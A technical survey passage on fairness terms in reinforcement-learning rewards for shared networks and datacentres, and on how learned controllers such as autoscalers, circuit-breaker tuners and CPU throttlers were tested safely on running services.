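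If a server rejects new requests once 50 are waiting, a safety test that triggers the fallback when the queue reaches 100 will never trigger it, however many requests the server rejects.

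## Fairness penalties: theory and experiments

A service can answer 99% of its requests on time while failing every request from a customer who sends the other 1%, and a penalty on service-wide p99 latency will stay at zero. To prevent this, an operator needs a separate fairness term in the reward or a separate constraint, and the right choice depends on who might be poorly served.

Fairness in networks and datacentres concerns how the system divides a limited resource, such as bandwidth or processor time, usually among traffic flows or *tenants* (customers who share the same machines).

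Agents that work towards a common goal also have to divide the burden. Nikolić, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026), in *The Optimization Trilemma*, consider households that shift when they use appliances to prevent a blackout. An average discomfort of 5 could mean that two households suffer 5 each, or that one suffers 10 and the other nothing. The paper therefore gives unfairness its own weight, alongside efficiency and average discomfort. One practical reason for this is that a household that keeps getting the worst hours may drop out and make the whole scheme less efficient.

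Researchers studying fairness in hiring and lending examine whether a system prefers one person or group over another without good reason. They don't necessarily aim for equal shares. A bank may lend to some applicants and refuse others, provided it doesn't favour the worse risks.

### Three ways to write fairness into the objective

One method penalizes a user for exceeding a fair share by subtracting λ·max(0, x − s) from the reward, where x is the amount the user receives and s is the fair share, for example the capacity divided by the number of users. Another requires Jain's index to be at least τ, which a Lagrange multiplier can enforce like any other constraint. A third replaces the total with a *concave utility*, which rises more slowly as a user's share grows, so an extra megabit is worth more to a user who has little. The best-known version, *proportional fairness*, sums the logarithms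 of the users' shares.

The three methods can disagree. Suppose two users share a link that carries 4 megabits a second:

| Shares | Excess over a fair share of 2 | Jain's index | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.39 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.10 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Cutting the first user from 3 to 1 helps nobody, but it removes the penalty and gives a perfect Jain's index. Only the sum of logarithms gets worse. With the penalty or Jain's index, the rest of the reward has to ensure that such waste lowers the total reward.

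The penalty can also waste capacity when one user has little to send. If the second user needs only 0.5 megabits, the first could use 3.5 without harming anyone, but the penalty would apply to 1.5 of those megabits.

Jain's index barely falls when one user in a large group gets nothing, so a floor of 0.85 still allows a system with 100 users to starve 15 of them. The logarithm prevents this because it tends to minus infinity as a share approaches zero. Cutting one user's share by 99% would be worthwhile only if the other 99 users each gained almost 5%, but the freed bandwidth gives them only 1% each.

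Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, use a family of utilities with an adjustable strength α:

$$\sum_i \frac{x_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

At α = 1, the logarithm takes the place of the fraction. At α = 0 the formula is just the total, and as α grows it approaches *max-min fairness*, which makes the smallest share as large as possible. Their example is two jobs that compete for one machine. If the first job earns 4 points for each minute of machine time and the second earns 1, the best division is:

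| α | Time for the first job | Points per minute, first job | Points per minute, second job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| very large | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Proportional fairness gives the jobs equal time, while max-min fairness gives them equal earnings. An operator therefore has to decide what to equalise before choosing α.

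A fairness penalty also depends on the period over which fairness is measured. Suppose two jobs take turns using the whole machine, one minute each. Over an hour they get equal time, but in any single minute only one job runs, so Jain's index for that minute is 0.5 and the sum of the logarithms of their shares is minus infinity. A fairness term calculated every minute would therefore penalize a schedule that is fair over the hour.

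Ju and colleagues avoid this by applying the utility to each user's expected total over a whole episode. The objective is then no longer a sum of per-step rewards, so the usual reinforcement learning methods don't apply directly. Instead, they search over how often the policy takes each action in each state. Each user's expected total is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so this is a standard convex optimisation problem.

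Because the method uses expected totals, it can still miss unfairness within an episode. If an episode lasts a day, a policy that tosses a coin each morning to choose which of two users to serve all day scores as well as one that alternates between them every minute, although the first leaves one user with nothing that day.

### Charging a flow for exceeding its share

Aurora, a 2019 controller, uses reinforcement learning to decide how fast a computer sends data over a network. Its reward is 10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × packet loss. Aurora trains with a single flow on the link, so its training doesn't cover sharing the link with other flows.

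In *Fair-Aurora*, a student course report, Mbrice and Liu (2026) added a penalty of λ times the amount by which a flow's throughput exceeds its estimated fair share. They trained one controller for each of four values of λ and ran each against an unmodified Aurora flow on a simulated link. The modified flow had the link to itself for the first 50 of 400 steps. They also tried two alternatives without the fair-share penalty. One gave the controller two extra inputs, the estimated number of competing flows and its own share of the capacity. The other raised the weight on packet loss from 2,000 to 8,000.

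| Controller | Jain's index | Modified flow (Mb/s) | Unmodified flow (Mb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unmodified flows | 0.901 | – | – |
| Share penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.806 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Share penalty, λ = 1 | 0.854 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Share penalty, λ = 2 | 0.876 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Share penalty, λ = 5 | 0.638 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Two extra inputs | 0.863 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Loss weight 8,000 | 0.873 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

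For two flows, an index of 0.9 means a 2:1 split and 0.64 means about 7:1. Every modified controller scored below two unmodified flows. According to the abstract, modest reward shaping gave the best fairness, but this is true only among the modified versions.

Each average covers 50 test episodes with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so its standard error is roughly 0.015. The differences between λ = 1, λ = 2 and the unmodified pair could therefore be due to chance. The scores at λ = 0.5 and λ = 5 are too low to be explained by variation between test episodes, but each comes from a single training seed, and another run with the same λ might have ended differently.

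Mbrice and Liu conjecture that the controller trained with λ = 5 learned to grab bandwidth early. It incurs no penalty while it is alone on the link, and it may then keep its high rate when the other flow arrives. An Aurora flow can raise its rate by 2.5% per step, so its rate could more than triple in 50 steps. But the other controllers had the same head start and didn't use it as much. Varying the length of the head start would test the explanation, but Mbrice and Liu leave that to future work.

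The penalty may also have been too small to discourage unfairness. If throughput has the same units in both terms, each extra unit adds 10 points to the reward, while the penalty subtracts at most 5, even at λ = 5. Exceeding the fair share would then have increased the total reward unless the resulting loss and delay outweighed the gain.

The estimate of the fair share also looks doubtful. Mbrice and Liu estimate the link's capacity as the flow's sending rate times its send ratio, which compares packets sent with packets delivered. When the network drops few packets, this product is close to the flow's own throughput. With two flows, the controller would then be penalized for about half of what it sends, whether it holds 90% of the link or 10%. This would discourage throughput in general and give the controller no particular incentive to slow down when its flow has too much bandwidth.

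The penalty may also have had little unfairness to correct. These two Aurora flows shared fairly well from the start, although earlier work had reported severe unfairness between Aurora flows. Mbrice and Liu suggest that training with up to 5% random packet loss made both flows quick to back off.

Each controller also ran against CUBIC, a common version of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. *Harm* is the fraction of its solo throughput that the CUBIC flow loses when it shares a link with the controller.

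| Controller | Throughput relative to CUBIC | Harm to CUBIC |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Aurora | 9.5 times | 0.243 |
| Share penalty, λ = 2 | 13.0 times | 0.327 |
| Two extra inputs | 11.4 times | 0.284 |
| Loss weight 8,000 | 5.2 times | 0.122 |

The share penalty increased the harm, while the stronger penalty for packet loss halved it. Harm varied so much between episodes (the standard deviations are around 0.3) that the increase could be due to chance, though the reduction is somewhat more convincing. The packet-loss penalty probably worked better because the flow can observe packet loss directly but has to estimate its fair share.

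The harm figures are much lower than one would expect from the throughput ratios. CUBIC averaged 0.32 megabits a second next to unmodified Aurora, which used 3.03. CUBIC lost about a quarter of its throughput, so it would have used only around 0.4 megabits a second alone. Most of Aurora's bandwidth was therefore capacity that CUBIC would have left idle, and an operator who forced the two flows to share the link equally would have wasted much of it.

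A flow that reacts strongly to loss also gets less bandwidth than a competing flow that doesn't. Against unmodified Aurora, the controller with the higher loss weight got 1.3 megabits and its rival got 2.2. Jain's index was 0.873, almost the same as the 0.876 at λ = 2, where the modified flow had the larger share, because the index does not depend on which flow gets more.

In one further run, flows joined and left the link. With three or four flows present, the fairness index was 0.92 to 0.95 for the controller with two extra inputs, 0.91 to 0.92 for unmodified flows, and 0.83 to 0.86 for the share penalty. One run is weak evidence, but giving the controller information about the number of flows may work better than penalizing it for a share it cannot measure.

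### A floor on Jain's index

Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, enforce a floor with a Lagrange multiplier. In their simulated hospital, three agents with different skills have to resuscitate a patient by fetching equipment, compressing the chest and giving rescue breaths in the right order. All three share a reward for progress. The constraint requires Jain's index of their workloads to be at least τ, and the training reward at each step is

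$$r - \lambda\,(\tau - J)$$

λ starts at zero, rises while the index is too low, and cannot exceed 20. The comparison includes learners without a fairness term and learners with a fixed penalty. Results are averages over five seeds:

| Method | Final λ | Task completed | Jain's index | Episodes meeting the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 83% | 0.33 | not reported |
| Fixed penalty | 10 | 87% | 0.43 | not reported |
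| Fixed penalty | 30 | 90% | 0.47 | not reported |
| Floor of 0.55 | 3.6 | 93% | 0.60 | 100% |
| Floor of 0.65 | 5.6 | 90% | 0.64 | 100% |
| Floor of 0.75 | 7.4 | 90% | 0.67 | 99% |
| Floor of 0.85 | 20.0 | 86% | 0.93 | 99% |

Without a fairness term, one agent did nearly all the work, and the index was close to 0.33, the lowest possible value for three agents. Every floor produced a more even workload than the fixed penalties did, and no floor reduced the completion rate below that of the learners without a fairness term.

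However, the last two columns contradict each other. If 99% of episodes had an index of at least 0.75, the average could not be below about 0.746, but the table gives 0.67. Similarly, the average could not be 0.64 if every episode met a floor of 0.65. The paper describes workload once as completed tasks and once as all actions except moving and waiting, so the columns may measure different things. An operator should rely on the index itself, which is below the floor in two of the four cases.

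The lower floors, 0.55 and 0.65, are weak because they allow one of the three agents to do nothing. If the other two share the work equally, the index is 0.667, which is close to the average of 0.64.

The result for the floor of 0.85 is the most impressive and the hardest to explain. In all five runs, λ ended at its cap of 20, and once there it acted as a fixed penalty. Yet fixed penalties of 10 and 30 gave an index below 0.5. The gradual rise from zero may have let the agents learn the task before the penalty became severe. Another possible explanation is that the fixed-penalty learners, whose design comes from earlier work, were penalised by a different formula. A run with λ fixed at 20 in the same formula would help distinguish between these explanations.

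λ may have stayed at the cap because the constraint applies to the running workload from the start of each episode. When one agent has completed the first task and the others have done nothing, the index is 0.33. After two tasks by different agents it is 0.67, so it cannot reach 0.85 before the third task. Discounting gives these early steps the most weight. A policy can therefore end every episode with an even workload and still violate the constraint on average, which keeps pushing λ up. A service that resets its counts every midnight would have the same problem in the small hours, unless the operator waits for enough requests before applying the floor.

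Ekpo and colleagues don't report how often the fixed-penalty learners met each floor, saying that those methods don't enforce one. But episodes with an index above 0.55 can be counted for any training method, and the comparison is incomplete without that count.

### Reward scales that favour some workloads

A learner can favour one tenant over another even if nobody wrote a preference into the reward. Hamadanian and colleagues found this when they trained a single neural network on three of their request-duplication workloads. The reward was set by tail latency, which might be 10 milliseconds in one workload and 500 in another.

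The network learns by reducing the squared error of its predictions. A 10% error is 1 millisecond in the fast workload and 50 milliseconds in the slow one, so after squaring, the slow workload's error counts 2,500 times as much. Without correction, the network performed best on the workload with the largest latencies, at the expense of the other two.

They recommend putting the rewards on a common scale if one network has to serve every workload. Choosing that scale is a decision about fairness. For example, if the operator divides each tenant's latency by that tenant's target, exceeding the target by 10% counts equally for every tenant.

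The workloads in this experiment ran at different times, so a perfect learner could have served all of them well. If tenants compete for the same servers at once, the scale also changes which policy is best. Saving the slow tenant 50 milliseconds would then justify delaying the fast one by 40 milliseconds, which is four times its normal latency.

### Who bears the cost of exploration

Exploration can be unfair even if the final policy treats everyone equally. A learner penalized for each failed request can keep its total penalty smallest by experimenting on tenants with little traffic. One that explores only when queues are short puts the risk on people who use the service at night. An operator can set a separate violation limit for each tenant, but must then adjust a multiplier for each one using far fewer measurements.

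Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, study a stricter rule for decisions about people. A lender, for example, repeatedly chooses between applicants from k groups without knowing how likely each group is to repay. With high probability, the learner must never give one option a higher chance of being chosen than another, even in the first round, unless the favored option has a higher expected reward.

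The best policy always satisfies this rule, since choosing the best option never favours a worse one. But many standard algorithms sometimes break the rule while learning, because they favour options they have rarely tried, which might turn out to be good but can also be worse.

Joseph and colleagues' fair algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each group's repayment rate and treats groups equally as long as their intervals overlap. Suppose the intervals are 70–85% for group A, 60–75% for B and 50–65% for C. A is clearly better than C. But B might be as good as A, and C might be as good as B, so the algorithm has to give all three the same chance of being chosen. It drops a group only when a gap separates it from the leading ones.

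With k groups, an ordinary algorithm can start to do better than guessing after a number of rounds proportional to k. The fair algorithm needs a number proportional to k³. For ten groups, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 rounds instead of 10. Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair algorithm can improve on the k³ rate. In their hardest case, neighbouring groups are either equal or differ by about 1/(3k). Telling these apart takes around k² observations of a group, so a learner that treats all k groups equally needs around k³ rounds to collect that many from each.

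If the learner also sees details of each applicant, fairness slows learning by an amount that depends on how those details determine the outcome. The slowdown is moderate if the expected reward is a weighted sum of the details. But if an applicant repays only when an unknown set of conditions all hold, a fair learner may need exponentially many rounds.

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) extends the rule to decisions with delayed consequences by comparing the long-term rewards of actions. The rule hinders learning much more in this setting. In the paper's example, the states form a chain, where one action moves a step forward and the other returns to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1.

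If the last state gives a reward of 0.5, both actions are equally good everywhere, and the fairness rule requires the learner to choose them equally often. If the reward is 1, moving forward is better. The learner can't distinguish these cases until it reaches the last state, so it has to choose at random until then. With 20 states, it needs 19 forward moves in a row, which takes about a million steps on average, or six months at 15 seconds a step. A learner without the rule could reach the last state in 19 steps.

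Allowing small differences in the probabilities doesn't stop the learning time from growing exponentially with the number of states. Allowing the learner to favour an action that is only slightly worse does, but the time still grows at least as fast as k^(1/(1−γ)), where k is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor. With two actions, this expression is about 1,000 for a discount factor of 0.9 and about 10³⁰ for 0.99.

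Jabbari and colleagues defend the strict rule because a long or continual learning process could badly mistreat the people it learns from. Forgiving even a small fraction of decisions would permit discrimination against an equally small group. They also concede that the rule is a minimum, since it allows a learner to favour group A whenever A is better but choose between the groups with equal probability whenever B is better.

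The rule prevents unjustified preferences during learning, but it does not protect tenants who share a service from starvation. In the example with two jobs, it allows the learner to give the machine permanently to the job that earns 4 points, because that action has the higher reward.

Later work changed the definition of fairness. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) extends merit-based fairness to groups. Ju and colleagues apply a concave utility to the users' returns and bound the total shortfall from the fairest policy during learning. Their bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes and linearly with the number of states, which avoids the exponential growth under the earlier definition.

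It disappears because their algorithm may favour actions it has little data on, which the rule of Jabbari and colleagues forbids. The average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero, but the algorithm can still treat users very unequally in the early episodes. The bound is also loose. With three users, ten states, five actions and 240 steps per episode, the bound on the average shortfall falls below 1 only after about 10¹⁴ episodes, ignoring constants, logarithms and a factor for the chosen utility.

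### Equal shares and latency targets

Sharing a machine equally can make every task miss its latency target. Suppose eight tasks arrive together, each needs one minute of a machine's time, and the target is five minutes. If they share the machine equally, all eight finish after eight minutes and miss the target. If the machine runs them one at a time, five meet the target, but the last one waits seven minutes to start. If a reward penalized both unfairness and missed targets, the weights on the two penalties would determine which schedule scored higher.

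*Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Duru, a system that serves language-model agents, which are programs that call a language model many times to complete one task. Duru gives fairness and the SLO separate roles, and it uses fixed rules rather than reinforcement learning.

Duru tracks two measures for each task. The *slowdown* is the time the task takes on shared hardware, including waiting, divided by the time it would take alone. The *normalised slowdown* compares the service the task was entitled to under equal sharing with the work it completed. A value of 1 means the task received its fair share, and a higher value means it received less.

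With equal sharing, all eight tasks in the example have a slowdown of 8 and a normalised slowdown of 1. The sharing is perfectly fair, but the machine is too small. If the machine runs one task at a time, the last task also has a slowdown of 8, but its normalised slowdown is 2.7, while the first task's is 0.125.

Duru uses the normalised slowdown to schedule tasks, giving priority to those furthest behind. It uses the plain slowdown to decide how much hardware to run, adding a GPU when the 99th percentile reaches five times the standalone time. Duru therefore shares existing capacity according to fairness and sets the amount of capacity according to the SLO. A learned system could separate the two decisions in the same way by training the router on a fairness objective and the autoscaler under an SLO constraint.

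Lee and colleagues also show that a reward based on typical performance can hide unfairness. A server can keep an agent's intermediate results in memory between calls, which saves work when the agent returns but leaves less room for others. In a test with 100 agents, keeping these results lowered the median normalised slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0 but raised the 99th percentile from 6.6 to 10.7. A controller rewarded for the median would learn to keep them, leaving some agents waiting longer.

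Waiting time alone can also mislead, because the same wait matters more for a short task than for a long one. Slowdown accounts for this by dividing a task's total time, including the wait, by its running time. A ten-minute wait gives a one-minute task a slowdown of 11 and a 100-minute task a slowdown of 1.1. Slowdown therefore suits tasks whose lengths range from seconds to hours.

Lee and colleagues tested the whole system by replaying, in a simulator, 48 hours of recorded traffic from a coding assistant. Duru completed 97.4% of tasks within five times their standalone duration, compared with 93.4% and 70.2% for two widely used systems with the same autoscaling rule. Duru also used fewer graphics processors than the better of the two, averaging 76 instead of 89.

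Serving agents fairly also helped meet the latency target in this test, probably because the agent furthest behind its fair share is often the one about to miss its deadline. In a lasting overload, however, the agents furthest behind would already have missed the target, and serving them first would delay others that could still meet it. Adding hardware prevents this only after a delay. In the simulation, a new processor took one to eight minutes to start, and the share of tasks finished on time dropped whenever traffic spiked.

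## Tests on running services

Most tests on running software use generated or recorded traffic, so a learner can break its limits hundreds of times without harming a customer.

### An autoscaler's first 400 episodes

In *AWARE* (2023), Qiu, Mao and colleagues measured how often an autoscaler broke its limits while it learned. They ran FIRM's learning controller on a five-machine Kubernetes cluster in a public cloud. It managed 16 kinds of program, such as image processing, data compression and web serving, with traffic taken from two weeks of Microsoft Azure records. The reward was FIRM's mix of a latency bonus and utilisation, but with the bonus capped at 1, so the controller gained nothing from responses faster than the target.

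Each episode lasted 100 decisions. Under the standard Kubernetes scaling rules, the same programs had about five SLO violations per 100 episodes. The third column below assumes that this rate held throughout.

| Episodes | Violations, as a multiple of the rules' | Approximate number | Processor utilisation compared with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 56.1 | 281 | 32% lower |
| 101–200 | 22.2 | 111 | 43% lower |
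| 201–300 | 12.7 | 64 | 22% lower |
| 301–400 | 10.1 | 51 | 10% lower |

Over 400 episodes, that makes about 500 violations for the learner and 20 for the rules.

Qiu and colleagues attribute most of the early violations to a shortage of resources. But in every block the learner also left more processor time idle than the rules did, so it must have allocated too little at some times and too much at others.

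The latency bonus was part of the reward from the first step. Violations fell by 82% between the first block and the fourth, so the learner probably learned from the bonus, but violations were still ten times as frequent as under the rules. The learner began to outperform the rules around episode 400, apparently in total reward. Because that total also includes utilisation, a higher score doesn't show that the learner had fewer violations.

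An operator may have to repeat some of the training whenever the service changes. When Qiu and colleagues moved a trained policy to a different program, its reward fell by 46% on average, and it needed about 230 more episodes to recover. A switch from low to high traffic lowered the reward by 22% and required 107 episodes of retraining.

### Starting from the rules' logs

AWARE avoids most of the early violations by leaving the Kubernetes rules in control at first. The system records each state, the action the rules took and the resulting reward, and the learner trains on these records without acting on the service.

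A learner trained on the logs of a rule-based controller may overestimate the value of an action that the controller never took in a given state, because the logs contain no results to correct the estimate. AWARE therefore adds a second model that proposes only actions resembling the logged ones.

The learner takes control once the average reward reaches a threshold, which Qiu and colleagues set to 130, roughly the average reward under the rules. When they set it higher, the measured reward never reached it and the rules stayed in control. This suggests that the test measures the reward from the rules, in which case reaching 130 does not show that the learner is ready.

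A test of the method used 11 physical servers and synthetic applications assembled from the 16 original programs. In 100 trials, starting from the logs cut violations before convergence by a factor of 16.9 and raised processor utilisation by 47.5%, compared with a learner that explored from the beginning. Applying that factor to the 500 violations in the earlier test would leave about 30, compared with 20 under the rules. This is only a rough guide, since the two tests used different machines and applications.

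The logs cover only the rules' usual behaviour. If the rules always run three replicas at a certain load, the logs don't show whether two would be enough. To find out, the learner still has to try two on the live service after it takes control.

AWARE also shortens relearning after a change. It summarises a new program's behaviour as a short list of numbers and gives this to the policy, which can then act as it would for similar programs. In tests on new workloads, the policy adapted 5.5 times faster than one that started from another program's trained network.

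### Failures that the controller did not measure

A Java service that depends on another service often has three protections. A *circuit breaker* immediately rejects new calls to the other service for a while if too many calls fail or are slow. A retry rule repeats failed calls, and a concurrency limit rejects calls when too many are in progress.

Barot and Borkhatariya (2026), in *When Online Adaptation of Resilience Policies Hurts*, describe AdaptR4j, a contextual bandit that chooses a complete set of these settings every minute. Its reward in the final version is

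$$r = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the p99 exceeds 500 ms} \\ \max(-2,\ u) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$u = 1 - \frac{\text{p99}}{500\ \text{ms}} - \frac{e}{0.05} - 0.5\max(0,\ R - 1)$$

Here e is the share of requests that fail, and R is the factor by which retries multiply the number of calls. With a p99 latency of 250 milliseconds, no failures and no retries, the reward is 0.5. A failure rate of 5% lowers it to −0.5.

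The first experiments seemed to go extremely well. Average rewards were +0.72 with moderate faults and +0.81 with severe ones, and p99 latency was 9 to 12 times lower than with the default settings. Then Barot and Borkhatariya compared the controller's measurements with those of the program that generated the requests:

| Test | p99 the controller measured | Errors the controller measured | Requests that failed |
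|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate faults, first version | 138 ms | 0.10% | 94.5% |
| Severe faults, first version | 106 ms | 0.06% | 97.4% |
| Moderate faults, corrected | 280 ms | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| Severe faults, corrected | 854 ms | 3.64% | 6.0% |

Two mistakes together produced the first two rows. The menu gave circuit-breaker thresholds as fractions, such as 0.50, but the software expected percentages. A breaker meant to open when half of all calls failed instead opened at 0.5%, in practice at the first error.

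The second mistake was to measure latency and errors inside the circuit breaker, at the call to the other service, which hid the consequences of the first. Rejected calls never got that far, so they did not count as errors, and their near-zero durations lowered the p99 that the controller measured. As a result, settings that rejected more requests scored better.

A heavier penalty would not have corrected this. At the measured error rate of 0.10%, the error term reduced the reward by 0.02 points, and doubling its weight would have increased the reduction to only 0.04. If the controller had counted every failed request, the same term would have reduced the reward by almost 19 points.

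Barot and Borkhatariya now measure at the point where the user's request enters the service and count every rejection as an error. In every run, they also compare the controller's figures with the load generator's, and they read the active settings back from the software after each change. The operator of a production service, which has no load generator, could compare the controller's figures with failure records from the users' side instead.

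### A restricted menu and a bounded penalty

The original design explored 30 settings, and its reward had no lower bound. Even with correct measurements, it earned less reward than the unchanged default settings in three of the four scenarios where the choice of settings could make a difference. Barot and Borkhatariya tested every setting and found that 16 of the 30 caused more than half of all requests to fail in at least one scenario, always because of a strict circuit breaker. The bandit kept returning to these settings to explore.

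They made three changes:

- The menu now contains only settings whose circuit breaker tolerates a failure rate of at least 45% and does not treat calls faster than 500 milliseconds as slow. This leaves 14 settings.
- The reward cannot fall below −2.
- If a setting's recent average reward is more than one point below the best setting's, the bandit does not choose it again for 30 minutes.

The bound keeps one bad minute from dominating an average. Without it, a minute in which every request fails scores about −20. If a setting has one such minute and scores +0.5 in the other 19, its average is −0.53 without the bound and +0.38 with it.

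The bound also gives bad and catastrophic settings the same reward. With a p99 of 250 milliseconds and no retries, the reward reaches −2 at a failure rate of 12.5%, so a setting that fails 13% of requests scores the same as one that fails them all. This makes the restricted menu more important for keeping the bandit away from the worst settings.

The table gives the average reward, then the percentage of requests that failed or took longer than a second. All rewards use the bounded formula. UCB1 is a simpler bandit that ignores the current state of the service.

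| Faults | Default settings | Original design | AdaptR4j with safeguards | UCB1, restricted menu | Best fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | −2.00 / 0.1 | +0.44 / 0.3 | +0.26 / 0.1 | +0.05 / 0.8 | +0.52 / 0.0 |
| Severe | −2.00 / 1.0 | −1.86 / 9.4 | −1.82 / 5.8 | −1.82 / 4.0 | −1.44 / 9.4 |
| 30% errors | −2.00 / 32.5 | −0.85 / 31.4 | −0.32 / 9.4 | −0.53 / 14.0 | +0.25 / 2.6 |
| Alternating delay | −0.84 / 0.0 | −0.76 / 8.5 | −0.45 / 2.3 | −0.60 / 0.4 | −0.76 / 0.0 |

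With the safeguards, AdaptR4j scored higher than the default in all four scenarios. The original design also did when Barot and Borkhatariya re-scored its runs with the bounded reward, so the claim that the original design was worse than doing nothing depends partly on the choice of reward. The failure rates don't depend on that choice, and by that measure the original design was worse than the default in three scenarios and slightly better in one.

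The default was also easy to beat on latency. It waits 500 milliseconds before retrying a failed call, so any request that needs a retry misses the 500-millisecond target. If more than 1% of requests need one, the p99 misses the target too. An operator could fix this without any learning by shortening the wait. With steady faults, the best fixed setting beat the bandit, which had to spend 15 to 20 minutes trying all 14 options. The bandit scored higher than every fixed setting only when the fault changed every five minutes.

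Most of the benefit seems to come from the safeguards rather than the learning method. Restricting the menu raised UCB1's reward under moderate faults from −0.35 to +0.05, and none of the differences between UCB1 and AdaptR4j was statistically significant. However, UCB1 ran only once per scenario, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

The resting rule is unlikely to have helped much under severe faults. Since no setting can average less than −2, the bandit can rest a setting only if the best one's recent average is above −1, and the best fixed setting averaged −1.44 under severe faults.

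All of these tests ran on one four-core laptop, with artificial faults and a single traffic pattern. Barot and Borkhatariya ran AdaptR4j three times in each of the four scenarios and every alternative once. They chose the rule for restricting the menu after seeing how all 30 settings performed in the same scenarios, so the rule may work less well on another service.

### Slow answers and failed requests

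In two of the four scenarios, AdaptR4j earned more reward than the default, but more requests failed. Under severe faults, 5.8% of requests failed, compared with 1.0% for the default. When the delay alternated, 2.3% failed, compared with none for the default.

This follows from the reward formula. If the p99 is 501 milliseconds and every request succeeds, the reward is −2. If a circuit breaker lowers the p99 to 400 milliseconds by rejecting 9% of requests, the reward is 1 − 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.6. At that latency, rejecting requests raises the reward as long as fewer than 11% fail. The best fixed setting under severe faults failed 9.4% of requests, so a better learner might have caused more requests to fail.

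Barot and Borkhatariya acknowledge that their reward favours fast partial failure and say that the trade-off should be configurable. That preference may be correct for some services, such as a live price feed, which might be better off without late answers. But most people buying a train ticket would rather wait another second than see an error.

In a fifth scenario, every call took at least 500 milliseconds, so no setting could meet the target. All of them scored −2, even though the original design failed 10.6% of requests and the default failed none. Once a violation is unavoidable, a flat penalty gives the controller no incentive to keep serving users.

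### Six hours of random settings

*Autothrottle* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) scores some violations differently from others. It limits the processor time of applications made of many microservices. Linux pauses a program that uses up its quota within a tenth of a second. A bandit sets how often these pauses may occur, and simple local controllers adjust each quota to match. The bandit chooses from nine levels for each of two groups of microservices, which gives 81 combinations.

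The bandit minimises a cost. If the service meets its latency target in a given minute, the cost is the processor capacity allocated, scaled to between 0 and 1. If it misses the target, the cost is the latency, scaled to between 2 and 3. Even the mildest violation therefore has a higher cost than the largest allocation that meets the target, and the cost rises with the severity of the violation until it reaches 3.

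The training procedure weakens this ordering. Because single-minute measurements are noisy, the bandit learns from the median cost of similar minutes with the same setting. This hides violations that occur in fewer than half of those minutes. For example, a setting that meets the target in six minutes out of ten has a median cost between 0 and 1, the same range as a setting that never misses.

Training starts with about six hours of random settings, when latency may exceed the target, according to the paper. Each setting runs for two minutes, and only the second minute counts, so that queues left by the previous setting have time to clear. That gives about 180 trials for 81 combinations. Afterwards, the bandit explores in 10% of minutes, trying only settings one level away from the best so far. This limits the harm from a single trial as long as neighbouring levels behave similarly.

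In a 21-day test on a cluster of Azure machines, with traffic recorded at a large cloud provider, Autothrottle missed its hourly p99 target five times. The Kubernetes rule missed it 71 times and used 12 more processor cores on average. These counts leave out the first day, when the researchers trained the bandit and tuned the rule. Leaving it out probably doesn't change the comparison, because Autothrottle's total would have been only 11 even if the service had missed its target in all six hours of random exploration. On a live service, however, users could have had slow responses throughout those six hours.

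### Safeguards on Microsoft's cloud servers

Microsoft runs many small management programs on each of its Azure servers. Wang, Crankshaw and colleagues (2022) counted 77 kinds and estimated that 35% could benefit from learning on the server itself, though none did so at the time. Their framework for building such programs, SOL, handles safety outside the reward. It requires developers to write separate checks on the data, the learned model and the effect on the server, and to specify a safe action for when a check fails.

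One of the three programs in the paper uses reinforcement learning to decide when to run processors faster than normal. A higher speed helps some customers' programs but wastes power on others. Every second, the controller picks one of three speeds, and 10% of the time it picks at random. If its recent choices have earned clearly less reward than the normal speed would have, SOL overrides the learned policy and returns to the normal speed. The random trials continue, so the learner can still recover.

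To test this check, the researchers broke the model so that it always chose the highest speed. On a program limited by its disk, which gains nothing from a faster processor, power use rose by 268% without the check and by 18% with it. Some of the 18% increase presumably came from the random trials.

Bad data and delays also caused harm. When 5% of the readings were impossible values, performance dropped by 17%, but discarding those readings prevented the loss. In another test, the model stopped responding for 30 seconds just as a program became idle. A controller that waited for the model kept the processor above normal speed and used 36% more power. SOL's controller, which waits at most five seconds before returning the processor to normal speed, used 3% more.

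A second program lends a customer's idle processor cores to other work and must return them before the customer needs them. It predicts how many cores the customer will use in the next 25 milliseconds. When the customer is using every available core, the usage reading is the same whether those cores are just enough or far too few. A learner that trains on such readings underestimates demand and takes away even more cores. The controller's own action hides the harm it causes, as with the hidden rejections in AdaptR4j. In the tests, training on these ambiguous readings raised customers' p99 latency by up to 40%. When SOL discarded them, the increase stayed well below 10%.

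SOL also monitors how long customers' programs wait for a processor, and returns all borrowed cores if the wait gets too long. The researchers call this check a lagging indicator because customers are already waiting when it triggers, so they recommend checking the model's predictions as well.

All these results come from one server with deliberately injected faults. They show that the checks can contain known kinds of failure, but not how often such failures occur across Azure or how many the checks would miss.

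### Learning without live trials

An operator can avoid exploration on a live service by training only on logs. Microsoft has trained a policy this way for *load shedding*, which means rejecting some requests so that the rest can succeed (Li, Zha and colleagues, 2023, *Mitigating Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems with Offline Reinforcement Learning*).

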